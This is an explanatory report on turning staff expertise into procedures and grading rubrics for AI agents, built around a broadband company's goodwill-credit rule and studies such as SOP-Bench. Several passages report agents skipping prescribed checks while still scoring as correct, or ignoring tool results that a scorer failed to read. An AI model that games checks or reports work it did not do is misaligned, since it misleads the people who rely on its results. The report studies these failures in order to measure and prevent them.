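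Staff start with a judgement that could turn out wrong and say where it applies, such as "When we have billed a customer wrongly, we should add a $20 credit to the correction." A topic such as "Goodwill credits" is not enough. Under "is", they record when the judgement holds, for example when the company billed a customer twice in May and the refund and the $20 settled her first complaint.

Under "but", they record a real case in which the same judgement failed. Writing "unless we billed correctly" isn't enough, because it only reverses the rule and adds no information. Suppose the company also billed another customer twice and gave him $20. He had received a goodwill credit in each of the previous six months, and the next month he demanded another, although his bill was correct.

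Staff then look for a single variable that explains why the judgement worked in one case and failed in the other. Li and Zhao write this as |Δ(IS, BUT | Ω)| = 1, where Ω is the area of work and Δ is the smallest set of variables that accounts for the change. If Δ is empty, the "but" has only restated the rule. If Δ contains several variables, for example because one customer had also spent an hour on hold, staff need to separate them by finding more closely matched pairs of cases. In this pair, the variable is the number of recent goodwill credits.

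Li and Zhao recommend describing the failure as a misjudgement of that variable. "We shouldn't have given him the credit" leads only to another prohibition, while "we didn't check how many he had already had" shows the next person what to check. Before acting, that person can ask how many goodwill credits the customer has had in the past 12 months. Li and Zhao call this a suspension, meaning that the company knows which fact matters but doesn't yet know its value in this case.

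The agent can look up that number in the billing system. Other questions have no answer in any database. If an earlier handler promised on the phone to "sort something out", somebody may have to decide whether the customer reasonably took that as a promise of money. The escalation rule can then send the case to a person along with that question.

After the agent acts, staff compare the result with the rule. The result may confirm the rule, lead staff to change a threshold (for example, from four earlier credits to three), or show that the rule lacks a variable. Suppose a customer has had five credits in a year, each after a real fault by the company. The agent refuses him a sixth after another fault, and he leaves. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the count doesn't distinguish credits for faults from credits for persistence. The rule needs a second variable, so staff start again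 with a new pair.

Li and Zhao give a logical argument for recording what experienced staff know. Suppose the procedure allows a credit only when the company made the mistake and the customer seldom asks for credits. One customer has already had seven credits and another's history failed to load, so neither meets the condition. The agent should refuse the first a credit and find out more about the second, but if it is told only that the condition isn't met, it has to treat them the same way.

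Staff can also use the method to quickly check a rule that sounds good. If nobody can remember a time the rule went wrong, it's probably too general to guide anyone, and they should narrow it until somebody can remember one.

It's harder to know when to stop looking. Li and Zhao offer a bound. If *T* cases in a row have revealed no new variable, then with confidence 1 − δ the chance that the next case will reveal one is at most 1 − δ^(1/*T*). After 60 such cases, at 95% confidence, the bound is just under 5%. A company with 400 complaints a week could still get nearly 20 a week that depend on something nobody has written down. The bound assumes that cases are independent and come from an unchanging stream, and that staff report the failures they see.

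O-I-B-A-R is still a conceptual proposal, and Li and Zhao report no field trial. They suggest testing agents or people on ordinary and borderline cases, once with the original rules and once with the added failures and questions. They accept that the method would look weaker if separate analysts found different variables in the same incidents. Such disagreement seems quite likely, because real complaints seldom differ in only one respect. But a company can easily ask staff for a case that broke the rule without adopting the rest of the method.

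### Inferring the rule from what experts did

All the methods so far need the expert to talk. In the tutoring study by Cho and colleagues, GPT-4o instead inferred the experts' steps from 320 conversations. Each conversation came with two replies to the same mistake, one from a novice tutor and one from an expert.

The researchers then divided novices at maths tutoring among five conditions. The 456 novices who remained after checks each replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o rated the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers subtracted each novice's average from the expert's score on the same mistake.

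| Guidance for the novices | Novices | Average gap behind the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| Steps GPT-4o drew from conversations, limited to three | 94 | 0.46 |
| Three-step guide from interviews with expert tutors | 87 | 0.43 |
| Steps GPT-4o drew from conversations, with no limit | 91 | −0.09 |

The gap between novices and experts was 0.52 points smaller with the unlimited steps from conversations than with the interview guide, and 0.93 points smaller than with no guidance. The estimated gap with those steps was negative, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.78 to 0.61, so it doesn't show that these novices had become better than experts.

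About four-fifths of the advantage over the interview guide came from scores for caring, which differed by 0.82 points. Scores for usefulness did not differ significantly. The model's second step told tutors to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60% of the replies in that group opened with something like "Good try". The interview guide listed encouragement as one of many options. So it isn't clear that the model found something experts can't put into words. An expert could easily say that she praises the attempt first if anyone asked, but she may not have thought it worth mentioning.

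The interview guide is also a poor proxy for everything experts can explain. An earlier team built it from interviews with four tutors. Its reader has to classify the error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind it, with about ten options each for the strategy and the intention. The model's guide gave eight direct instructions. A better-written guide from the same interviews might have narrowed the gap.

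GPT-4o rated the replies and may have favoured those that followed its own advice, so the researchers also had eight people with tutoring experience rate 40 replies. Their ranking agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's for caring (correlation 0.79) but less well for usefulness (0.54). Grok, a rival model, gave a similar pattern of scores for the novices. When models wrote the replies instead of people, two newer Claude models largely reproduced the results, but the older Claude 3 Haiku did not. In that part of the study, general teaching tips from university websites scored about as well overall as the model's guide, although the guide scored higher on usefulness.

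This evidence comes from primary-school maths and a single short session. A tutor's reply to a child also shows most of what the tutor did, whereas a goodwill credit doesn't show most of the work behind it. Still, the result suggests a cheap first step for a company that already has records of good work.

### Mining tickets, recordings and traces

The broadband company has thousands of old complaints, but only one reply to each. It could recreate the tutors' pairs by having experienced handlers rewrite newcomers' replies to a hundred complaints. A model could then propose rules and list the complaints that support or contradict each one. Screen recordings would show what handlers looked up. Traces from an agent already being trialled would show where it guessed and where a reviewer corrected it. Li and Zhao suggest that AI should propose counterexamples and questions, while people remain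 responsible for the rule itself and for determining whether an incident happened as described.

Even this may not work for some judgements. In *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Sarah O'Connor describes how the investment firm Bridgewater tried using language models to pick out news that mattered to its investors. Leading models were right about half the time, and better instructions didn't help. Bridgewater then had its experts help train a smaller model on the firm's own examples, and that model was right about 85% of the time. Training like this can reproduce a judgement that nobody has managed to write down, but it leaves the company without a written standard for a grader to apply or for a manager to quote when a customer asks why she got nothing.

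Records also preserve bad habits. Li and Zhao cite research on hospitals, where front-line staff worked around recurring problems and so left the causes in place. In the records, a workaround can look like skill. Suppose the broadband company used to judge its handlers on how quickly they ended calls, and some learned to offer a $20 credit as soon as a customer raised his voice. A model trained on those calls would pick up the real pattern that handlers give credits to angry customers, and the agent would then give one every time.

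More records won't fix this if they contain the same habit. The company has to choose whose work to learn from, leave out periods when a different policy applied, and show each proposed rule to experienced staff. "Would you teach this to a new colleague?" is a better question than "Is this what we do?", because handlers may well answer yes to the second question about a habit they would be embarrassed to pass on.

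### Why staff may keep it to themselves

Interviews and reviews depend on people who may have good reasons not to help, most obviously that they expect the agent to take their jobs. Michelle (2026), in *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement*, reported a survey of 4,000 knowledge workers by the technology company Adaptavist, in which 35% said they withheld knowledge for fear that AI would replace them and 38% were reluctant to train colleagues. People may understate or exaggerate such things in a survey, but a company that interviews ten handlers should expect a few of them to hold something back. Trattner (2026), in *The question behind AI panic*, adds that workers may also hide how much faster AI has made them, since that too can make them look replaceable.

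Fear of blame may also keep staff quiet. Li and Zhao's method depends on stories of failure, which colleagues tell each other freely over lunch. Staff may stop reporting failures if each one goes into a dated record with a name on it, held by the manager who writes their appraisals. The company may then take the lack of reports as proof that its rules are complete. Li and Zhao suggest considering whether a record needs a name, who may read the original story, and whether to keep these records apart from disciplinary ones.

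Staff can also lose standing without losing their jobs. O'Connor cites Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer who sent managers with stopwatches into American factories in the early 20th century to write down what workers knew. Management then used these records to dictate how workers did each task and how long it should take. Workers hated losing their discretion, and strikes followed. Similarly, colleagues who used to ask an experienced handler about difficult customers may consult the agent's instructions instead.

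Some employers have gone ahead anyway. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) reports that Meta told its American staff in April that it would record their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screens to give its models examples of how people use computers. When an employee asked about opting out, the chief technology officer replied that there was "no option to opt out" on a work laptop. More than 1,800 people signed a petition. Meta promised to use the data for no other purpose, but in the same month it announced it would cut about a tenth of its workforce.

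Technology workers in China told *MIT Technology Review* that their bosses had instructed them to document their work so that agents could take over parts of it. Tangermann's *Chinese Workers Horrified as Bosses Direct Them to Train Their AI Replacements* describes a program called Colleague Skill, which began as a joke but could write a manual for a colleague's job from their chat history. One worker who tried it found the result surprisingly good. The Insider's *Китайских работников IT-сферы массово заставляют тренировать собственных ИИ-заменителей*, a Russian account of the same reporting, adds that one developer felt reduced to a set of modules after documenting his work. Neither account mentions employers offering anything in return.

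When its automated quality systems fell short, Ford paid for experienced workers' knowledge by rehiring veteran engineers. O'Connor writes that their job was to improve the systems. She expects workers to gain bargaining power if their knowledge is hard to write down, and companies to struggle if staff distrust them or doubt that they will share in the gains. The broadband company could give handlers paid time for the interviews, guarantee their jobs for a fixed period and let them decide the disputed cases that the agent passes on. These offers would address the objections that staff raise, though nobody has shown that they produce better instructions.

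A company that offers staff nothing in return for their knowledge may get a document that an agent can't use. Koki Xu, a product manager in Beijing, published a tool that rewrites a worker's manual in language too general for an agent to use. The worker can choose a light, medium or heavy setting, depending on how closely the boss is likely to check. A manager who only reads the rewritten manual may see nothing wrong with it. She is more likely to notice the problem if she has an agent use the manual to handle 20 old complaints it hasn't seen, and asks an experienced handler to review its work.

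## Writing procedures an agent can follow

A procedure worded well enough for people can still fail an agent. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the patient registration procedure of the University of North Texas Health Science Center. Steps 4 and 6 both tell staff to verify the patient's insurance, but neither explains how to do it or why staff should do it twice. People who know the work can fill that gap, but the researchers, most of them at Amazon, found that it confused language models. They write that such gaps are common in business procedures.

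The fix is short once somebody knows the answer. For example, step 4 might be to check that the policy is active, and step 6 to check that it covers the treatment the doctor has since ordered. Each step would also include the name of the database to use.

### The parts of a usable procedure

A procedure starts with its scope, meaning the cases it covers and the nearby cases it doesn't. If the broadband company's agent treats a request to cancel as a billing complaint, it may offer a credit to a customer who only wanted to leave.

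The procedure next lists the inputs, the facts the agent needs before it can decide, with where to find each one and the values it can take. Nandi and colleagues contrast "calculate smoking risk using preferred methodology", which leaves the agent to pick a methodology, with an instruction that lists the permitted values (never, former, current).

Each step should name its tool. Staff know whether "check the history" means the billing history or the log of phone calls, but an agent may not. Removing tools that the agent doesn't need also helps. When Nandi and colleagues gave an agent 26 tools for a video-labelling task, it succeeded 20.8% of the time, compared with 37% when it had only the six relevant tools.

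Words such as "long", "repeated" and "recent" need thresholds, because otherwise the agent will choose its own. Staff find exceptions by looking for cases where a rule produced the wrong result. Each exception belongs beside the step it changes, and escalation rules belong in a separate section.

The last part of a procedure is the definition of done. An agent may stop after writing "I have credited your account" even if the billing system rejected the credit. The procedure should therefore define "done" by what the company's records show.

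### The goodwill credit, before and after

The broadband company's old instruction was "offer a goodwill credit where appropriate". After interviewing handlers, the company might replace it with the procedure below. All the figures and tool names are invented.

| Part | New text |
|---|---|
| Scope | Use this procedure when a customer complains about a bill or an outage. A goodwill credit is money beyond what we owe. Correct any billing error first, under the refund procedure. |
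| Inputs | The account number, the customer's message, and the records from step 1. |
| Step 1: look up the records | Before deciding anything, you MUST call `get_bills` for the last three bills, `get_contacts` and `get_credits` for the past 12 months, and `get_outages`. |
| Step 2: look for a fault | We are at fault if we charged more than the agreed price, charged twice, or had an outage of 24 hours or more that the network team has confirmed. If we are not at fault, give no credit and go to step 5. |
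| Step 3: check earlier credits | Give no credit, and go to step 5, if we have already given one for this fault. Do the same if the customer has had three or more goodwill credits in the past 12 months that did not follow a fault of ours. |
| Step 4: set the amount | Post $20 with `post_credit`. Post $40 instead if we had promised in writing to correct the fault and did not. The customer's tone does not change the amount. |
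| Step 5: reply | Tell the customer what you decided and why. If you gave a credit, state the amount and the bill on which it will appear. |
| Exception | If the network team has not yet confirmed an outage, do not credit it. Tell the customer that we will decide within three working days, and set that date with `reopen_case`. |
| Escalation | Call `escalate`, and promise nothing, in these cases. A lookup fails twice: ask what the missing record contains. The customer says a handler promised money by phone: ask whether we did, and how much. The customer mentions a death or serious illness: ask what we should offer. |
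| Done | The customer has a reply, and either the billing system shows the credit or the case record gives the reason for refusing it. If you escalated, the manager has your question and the records. An unconfirmed outage stays open. |

A customer the company billed twice now gets $20 whether he is calm or furious. Someone who asks every month for money off gets nothing unless the company has made a mistake. The customer whose five earlier credits all followed real faults can still get a sixth, because step 3 doesn't count those. The polite customer who wrote three times about a $6 overcharge gets $40 for the broken promises.

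Writing the procedure also made the company settle questions it had put off. A customer now gets one credit per fault, so writing twice about the same bill no longer brings a second credit. The company also made an exception for outages, where waiting for the network team takes priority over settling every complaint in one reply.

Another problem is that step 3 depends on knowing why the company gave each earlier credit, which the old records probably don't show. The company must record a reason with each new credit, and until it has a year of these records, somebody will have to look up the reasons for older credits. A procedure can read well and still be impossible to carry out, and the company will notice only if it runs the steps on real accounts.

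### How well agents follow written procedures

Nandi and colleagues built SOP-Bench to measure how well agents carry out written procedures. Experts in 12 business areas drafted the procedures, basing them on real industrial ones. An AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then listed the data fields, revised the drafts to match them, and generated test cases and simulated tools. The experts checked each output. The revised version of February 2026 contains 2,411 tasks.

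The researchers tried 11 models in two kinds of agent. A function-calling agent calls tools directly, while a ReAct agent writes out its reasoning before each call. Claude 4 Opus had the best average in both, at 68% and 72%, but no combination of model and agent did best on every task. The best score was 100% for patient intake and 57% for checking that a business is legitimate (58% in the paper's table). It was 79% for customer service, where the agent diagnoses faults from account records, as a broadband company's agent might.

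These scores are already old. The first version, from June 2025, reported averages of 27% for function-calling agents and 48% for ReAct agents, but later tests of other models have superseded those figures. The conference version, *SOP-Bench* (2026), was published in August but repeats February's result tables, so it includes none of this year's leading models.

The scores are also hard to interpret because the researchers made the procedures difficult on purpose. They told the model to use industry jargon, long technical sentences and cross-references between sections, and not to use lists. They also added irrelevant details and tools that nearly duplicated one another. Real procedures often look like this, so the test is realistic, but a low score may reflect the writing as much as the agent. A company writing for its own agent can use plain words, short sentences and lists, and leave out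 cross-references, irrelevant details and near-duplicate tools.

Other scores may be too high. *MENTOR* (2026) found that SOP-Bench's scorer doesn't read the details an agent enters into a tool. In patient intake, agents often looked up a patient's insurance, ignored the result and registered the patient with wrong information. The scorer still accepted these runs, so the 100% score for patient intake may include runs that a hospital would reject.

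Short procedures don't guarantee compliance either. *MANTRA* (2026) ran six models five times each on 285 procedure-following tasks, and no model reached very high compliance. Tasks with shorter manuals and fewer tools seemed harder, because those tools were more complicated to use. If a billing tool needs a dozen fields in exactly the right format, simplifying the tool may help more than rewriting the procedure.

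### Obligations, tools and thresholds

*One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) rewrote SOP-Bench's procedures to see how much the wording matters. The new versions use RFC 2119, a convention from internet standards that gives fixed meanings to words such as MUST (an absolute requirement), SHOULD (a recommendation) and MAY (an option). For example, "Calculate the safety data sheet score" became an instruction that the agent MUST call a particular scoring tool.

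A preliminary study of 8,618 trials tested the rewriting on one model, DeepSeek V3.2. Across 12 kinds of task, the model got 61% right with the original procedures and 83% with the rewritten ones. Adding information about the tools to the end of the original procedures raised the score by only 0.7 points.

Schabert and Peters mention early experiments in which inserting only the capitalised keywords brought negligible improvement, though they give no figures. In the broadband company's procedure, for example, "You MUST offer a goodwill credit where appropriate" would be no clearer than the old line. The rewriting that worked also matched each step to an exact tool and its inputs, stated the decision thresholds and covered unusual cases. Schabert and Peters didn't test these three additions separately, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

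The 22-point gain shrinks to about 18 points if only grounded answers are counted. Schabert and Peters counted an answer as grounded if it was correct and the agent had called at least half of the expected tools. Hardly any correct answers were ungrounded with the original procedures, but about 5% were with the rewritten ones, because clear thresholds let the model infer an answer from the case details without running the checks.

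The gain may also shrink on new tasks. Schabert and Peters corrected several rewritten procedures after pilot runs on the same tasks they used in the final evaluation. They acknowledge that the corrections may be specific to those tasks.

### Releasing one step at a time

An agent normally receives the whole procedure at the start and must work out which step comes next. Schabert and Peters compared this with a server that releases each step only after the agent has reported what it did on the previous one. The main study had 15,475 trials on 13 kinds of task, using four open-weight models. Both methods used the same rewritten procedures. The table covers 12 kinds of task, and each pair of figures gives the result for the whole procedure first, then for single steps.

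| Model | Called at least half the expected tools | Correct and called at least half the tools | Change in all correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B (small) | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points (could be chance) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points |

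All four models used the required tools more reliably, but the three larger ones got fewer answers right. The larger models could already navigate the whole text, and with single steps they could no longer look ahead or take shortcuts that happened to work. The small model seems to have struggled with the long document itself, but about two-thirds of its improvement in the middle column came from cases it had previously got right without doing the checks.

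The trade-off is clearest in the task of checking whether a business is legitimate, where the procedure tells the agent to verify registration, licences, tax details and owners. When the models received the whole procedure at once, between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that skipped most or all of the prescribed checks. When they received one step at a time, that share fell to 8% for Ministral and zero for the others. But DeepSeek's correct answers also fell, from 73 out of 90 to 35, so a manager who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the version that skipped the checks.

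The measure of adherence is loose because it ignores the order of the calls, the details the agent entered and whether it used the results. If a run counts as adherent only when it calls every expected tool, GLM 5 and Kimi do slightly worse when given one step at a time, although Schabert and Peters warn that the benchmark doesn't reliably list which tools each case needs. The server also sent some extra instructions with the steps, so the study can't separate the effect of withholding later steps from the effect of shorter, more specific messages.

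The benefit of single steps depends on the kind of procedure. They raised the grounded score by an average of 40 points for detecting fake web traffic, where agents had often ignored the written procedure. They lowered it by 22 points for classifying videos, where the right path depends on what the agent finds. Single steps also cost two to three times as much to run.

Single steps did make mistakes easier to trace. In pilot runs of the customer service procedure, they lowered accuracy by 14 points. The step records showed that the model stopped at the first match, and the text listed the conditions for escalating a case before the conditions for treating it as resolved. A correctly worded escalation rule can therefore still fail because of its position. Another agent swapped the order in under a minute, and the drop in accuracy shrank to 4 points.

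A mixture probably makes sense for the broadband company. Software can enforce the four lookups in step 1, which are the same for every complaint. The agent can then read the rest of the procedure all at once, because it needs to see all three options to choose between a credit, an exception and an escalation.

### How specific to be

The company could keep adding thresholds indefinitely, so it needs a way to decide when to stop. Lawyers have long faced the same choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. (A "quality standard" can contain both rules and standards in this legal sense.) In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by timing. Lawmakers settle what a rule requires before people act, while a court settles much of what a standard requires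 afterwards.

A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because somebody has to investigate and decide in advance. It then takes less work to use, because drivers, their lawyers and the court don't each have to work out what the law requires in the case at hand. Kaplow concluded that rules tend to be better for situations that come up often, and standards for rare or varied ones, because lawmakers writing rules for those would spend effort on cases that may never arise.

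Suppose, as a simplification, that writing a rule costs *F* more than writing a standard, and that judging each case costs *s* under the standard and *r* under the rule. The rule pays for itself once the number of cases exceeds *F* / (*s* − *r*). Say the broadband company's managers would spend $1,800 of their time agreeing on a rule for double billing, and the rule would cut the cost of reviewing each credit from $3 to 50 cents. It would pay off after 720 cases, which takes 18 weeks at 40 double billings a week. If ten customers a year ask for a credit after a death in the family, a rule that costs the same would take 72 years to pay off, so the new procedure sends those customers to a manager.

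A company has two reasons to write rules somewhat earlier for an agent than it would for its staff. An agent can apply a vague standard for a few cents, so the standard looks cheap until somebody has to review the results. The agent also has to predict what a reviewer will later think meets the standard, and if it predicts wrongly, it repeats the mistake in every similar case.

Kaplow treated crudeness, a common objection to rules, as separate from the distinction between rules and standards. A rule can have many conditions, and a standard can leave out relevant factors. Step 3, for example, excludes credits that followed a fault, which makes the rule fairer without going back to "where appropriate".

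The company can also wait before writing a rule. Kaplow noted that a standard can turn into something like a rule when later courts follow earlier decisions. Similarly, if managers have decided 30 cases about promises made by phone, nearly always the same way, the company can write down their usual decision as a rule and keep sending unusual cases to the managers.

### When more text helps and when it hurts

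Each new rule also makes the procedure longer, and a longer procedure may not help. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' performance on the same tasks with and without "skills", which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with ready-made programs or examples. People wrote each skill for a type of task, and the researchers checked that it didn't give away answers. Across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and agent software, skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

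That average probably overstates how much written guidance helps. The researchers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and the most helpful skills often included working programs, which a written procedure doesn't. Gains also varied, from 4 to 26 points between combinations and from 10 points in mathematics to 29 in natural science, with 13 in office work.

Guidance helped less when it went beyond standard length. Compact and standard-length skills raised success by 19 and 21.5 points, detailed ones by 14.5, and exhaustive documentation by 0.7. *SoK* (2026) summarises results from the benchmark's first version, in which exhaustive documentation lowered success by 2.9 points. Tasks with four or more skills also gained less than tasks with one to three. Harder tasks may have had longer guidance, so length may not explain the whole difference.

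On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with guidance than without it, by up to 7.4 points. Some skills prescribed a much more elaborate method than the task needed. Others replaced a better approach the agent would otherwise have used, or directed it to software it couldn't debug. Li, Liu and colleagues recommend that skill authors state when a method doesn't apply and provide a simpler alternative. The broadband company's procedure should do both, because a customer who asks only when his $20 credit will appear doesn't need four lookups and a new decision about fault.

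Agents did worse when asked to write their own guidance. In three combinations, success fell 8 to 12 points below the result with no guidance. Sometimes the agent didn't find the files it had written, and sometimes it had confidently written guidance that was wrong. But a model can improve guidance if it gets feedback from tests. In *Skill∞* (2026), an agent solved 45.5% of the benchmark's tasks without guidance, 56.4% with guidance from people and 60.7% with guidance that software had repeatedly revised. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) found something similar on UCSB SOPBench, a separate benchmark despite its name. A procedure revised in response to results raised a Qwen model's score from 52.8 to 66.3.

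Software developers similarly leave standing instructions for coding agents in files with names such as AGENTS.md. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four agents with and without such files on 438 programming tasks. Files written by a model slightly lowered success and files written by developers slightly raised it, but neither change was large enough to rule out chance. The agents did follow the instructions, and they explored and tested more, which raised costs by over 20% on average. Overviews of the project didn't help, possibly because the agents could read the project for themselves.

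*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs. The agents failed because they wrote the wrong code, which no fact in the file would have prevented. This was a small study by one independent researcher, and it could rule out only effects larger than about 10 to 15 points. The evidence on efficiency conflicts. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that agents with these files finished about 20% faster and produced about 20% less text.

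SkillsBench and the AGENTS.md studies tested different kinds of text, so their results don't necessarily conflict, even though they appear to. Skills explain how to do specialised work that a model may know little about, whereas many AGENTS.md files describe things an agent can find by looking. The company's rule on goodwill credits should be worth including because the agent can't look it up anywhere, but a page about the company's history and commitment to its customers probably isn't.

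Anthropic's reports on Project Vend, in which a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office, give a less controlled example. In the first phase, the model sold goods below cost and gave discounts to employees who talked it into them. In the second phase, Anthropic made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and the shop did better. Anthropic thought the procedures had helped, but it also introduced newer models and better tools, so the reports can't show how much of the improvement came from the procedures.

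The broadband company can measure this by running the agent on the same complaints with the old line, the new procedure and a longer version that includes every exception staff can remember. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping standing instructions only if they help enough to justify including them in every task, and warns that an average showing no improvement can hide gains on some tasks and losses on others. The longer version might handle disputed phone promises better and simple double billings worse. The company could then move the rules on phone promises into a separate procedure that the agent opens only when a customer mentions one.

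## Turning quality into criteria

To find out which version of its procedure works best, the broadband company has to judge the replies each version produces. A manager asked to define a good reply will probably say that it is accurate, clear and kind, but two graders can accept that definition and still disagree about half the replies. Most people find it easier to say what is wrong with a particular reply, so the company can start with those criticisms and work towards a rubric.

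### Starting from faults

The company might collect 50 of its agent's real replies, including some that look good and some from each common kind of complaint. Two experienced handlers read each reply alongside its trace and the customer's bills, and write down in their own words whatever is wrong with it. They should do this before anyone gives them a list of faults, or they will probably look only for those. They then group their notes and read more batches until no new groups appear.

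*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) used much the same method to study faults in rubrics themselves. It divided 85 rubrics into four batches, and three experts wrote free-form critiques of the first. In later rounds, the experts labelled the next batch with the faults listed so far and wrote new critiques for anything the list didn't cover. They also criticised the list where labels overlapped or definitions were unclear.

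Suppose the company's handlers end up with six groups. Nine replies gave the wrong amount, and 12 left out the notice about the independent ombudsman that the law requires in every decision on a complaint. Fourteen gave no reason for the decision, 11 ignored one of the customer's questions, 8 didn't name the bill on which a credit would appear, and 6 contained internal codes. The company's procedure never mentioned the ombudsman, so the notice belongs in step 5 as well as in the rubric.

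Each group becomes a statement that a grader can mark true or false by pointing to a sentence in the reply or an entry in the records. "Unclear", for example, becomes "gives the reason for the decision". The handlers then ask whether a reply's other strengths could make up for failing a statement. If they couldn't, the statement is a gate. A wrong refund or a missing legal notice fails a gate, however clear or polite the reply is. A stray internal code does not, because a reply that contains one may still be excellent.

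Dixit and Hosseini (2026) used a version of the experts' list that covers eight rubric faults in *Are We Grading Properly?*. It also works as a checklist for a new rubric. The first four faults concern single criteria, and the rest concern the rubric as a whole. The examples are invented.

| Fault | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective wording | "Is suitably apologetic" | "Apologises for the company's mistake" |
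| Several requirements in one | "Apologises, states the amount and names the bill" | Write three criteria |
| Nothing to check against | "States the correct amount", with no records attached | Give the grader the bills and the procedure |
| Wrong or rigid requirement | "Offers the customer a credit" | Require a credit only where the procedure does |
| Missing criterion | Nothing about the ombudsman | Add it |
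| Easy to game | One point for every charge the reply mentions | Points for explaining the disputed charge |
| Doesn't separate good replies from bad | "Is written in full sentences" | Drop it |
| Same thing counted twice | Two points for giving a reason, minus two for giving none | Keep one of them |

### Two gates and eight points

The company's finished rubric, with invented weights, has two gates and four weighted criteria.

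| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| The amount in the reply and in the billing system is the amount due under the procedures | Gate |
| The reply tells the customer how to take the complaint to the ombudsman | Gate |
| It gives the reason for the decision | 3 |
| It answers every question the customer asked | 2 |
| It names the bill on which a credit will appear, or says there will be no credit | 2 |
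| It contains no internal codes | 1 |

Suppose the company billed a customer twice in May. The agent refunds the second charge, adds the $20 credit, explains what happened, names the June bill and includes the ombudsman notice. It uses no internal codes but ignores her question about whether this will happen again. The reply passes both gates and meets the criteria worth 3, 2 and 1, so it scores 6 out of 8, or 75%. If the agent had credited $40 instead, the reply would have failed regardless of its score on the other criteria.

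The company could have made the gates ordinary criteria worth 3 points each, for a total of 14. A reply with the wrong amount and no other fault would then score 11 out of 14, or 79%, and so would a reply with the right amount but no reason for the decision. No pass mark could reject the first and accept the second. In *AdaRubric*, Ding (2026) gives a similar example of an agent that scores 5 out of 5 for searching and for extracting information but 1 for reasoning. Its weighted average of 3.8 clears an overall pass mark of 3.5, so Ding sets a minimum for each dimension.

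Making every important criterion a gate would reject many good replies, because graders make mistakes. If a grader wrongly fails a good reply on any given gate 3% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, two gates reject about 6% of good replies, five reject 14% and ten reject 26%. The weights on the other criteria reflect how much the managers think each one matters, which can't be determined by counting faults.

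### Four ways to judge a reply

True-or-false criteria are only one way to judge a reply, and the alternatives catch different things.

| Method | What it measures | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no criteria | Whether the reply meets stated requirements | Writing the criteria | Degrees of quality, and anything nobody listed |
| Rating scale | How well the reply does one thing | Describing each level | Small differences, if graders read the levels differently |
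| Comparison with a model answer | How close the reply is to an expert's | An expert answer for every test case | Good replies that differ from the expert's |
| Choice between two replies | Which one is better | A second reply to each complaint | Whether either is good enough |

Under the company's yes/no criteria, a reply that blames "a billing error" gets the same 3 points as one that shows the customer both May charges. A three-level scale could separate them if the company described each level, for example 0 for no reason, 1 for a general reason and 2 for a reason that refers to the customer's own bill. A rubric can mix the two formats. In *WHBench* (2026), a test of models on women's health, four of the 23 criteria use three-level scales to give partial credit.

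A reference answer works well for checking a refund amount, which has one correct value, but badly for checking the wording around it. Ding compared several automatic scores with people's ratings of agents' work. ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference answer, had an average correlation of only 0.29 with the human ratings, while a model that graded the work without a rubric reached 0.62.

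An expert's answer may also leave out things that other experts want. For *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), physicians at major Chinese hospitals answered 285 medical cases, and a second group graded the answers against 30 yes/no criteria per case. On average the answers met only 10 of the 30, probably both because the physicians left out a lot and because the criteria demanded more than a good physician would normally write. Zheng and colleagues therefore set 10 criteria as the minimum, and a model's answer that meets fewer scores zero. A company could use a minimum like this where no single criterion is essential but an answer that meets only a few is useless.

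Handlers can choose the better of two replies with little preparation, even when they can't say what makes a reply good. The company could use these choices to compare two versions of its procedure. But if both replies give the wrong refund, the handler will still choose one of them.

The company can combine these methods by having software compare the posted amount with the correct one and a person or model judge the explanation. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, a medical benchmark that takes this approach. Agents work with simulated patient records, and the benchmark's 670 checkpoints combine automatic checks of the records with rubric-based grading of the agents' reasoning and notes.

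### Criteria from people's preferences

A list of faults can miss qualities that make one acceptable reply better than another. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) looked for such qualities in agent-written software by analysing the reasons people gave for preferring one result to another. Experts reviewed the concerns raised and settled on 11 dimensions in three groups. They gave accuracy 50% of the weight, code quality 35% and user experience 15%. Among the individual dimensions whose weights the paper reports, carrying out the user's request had the highest weight, at 22.5%, followed by whether the code runs, at 20%.

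Graders scored each dimension 0, 1 or 2 against a written description. Two people scored each piece of software, and a third read their reasons, examined the software and set the final score. An AI grader given the same descriptions didn't match these scores closely enough, so the researchers rewrote its instructions over several rounds to specify the evidence each score required. The AI grader then agreed with people on whether a score should be zero about as often as people agreed with one another. It matched human agreement on the exact score only for some dimensions, such as architecture.

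Shi and colleagues also turned low scores into instructions for the agents. On 129 tasks based on real requests, this raised the average score by 10 points across 19 combinations of model and agent software. Agents that were given the original request again improved less. In one task, an agent had built the inner workings of a workflow program but left a placeholder for the user's screens. After receiving the instructions, it added working pages and forms.

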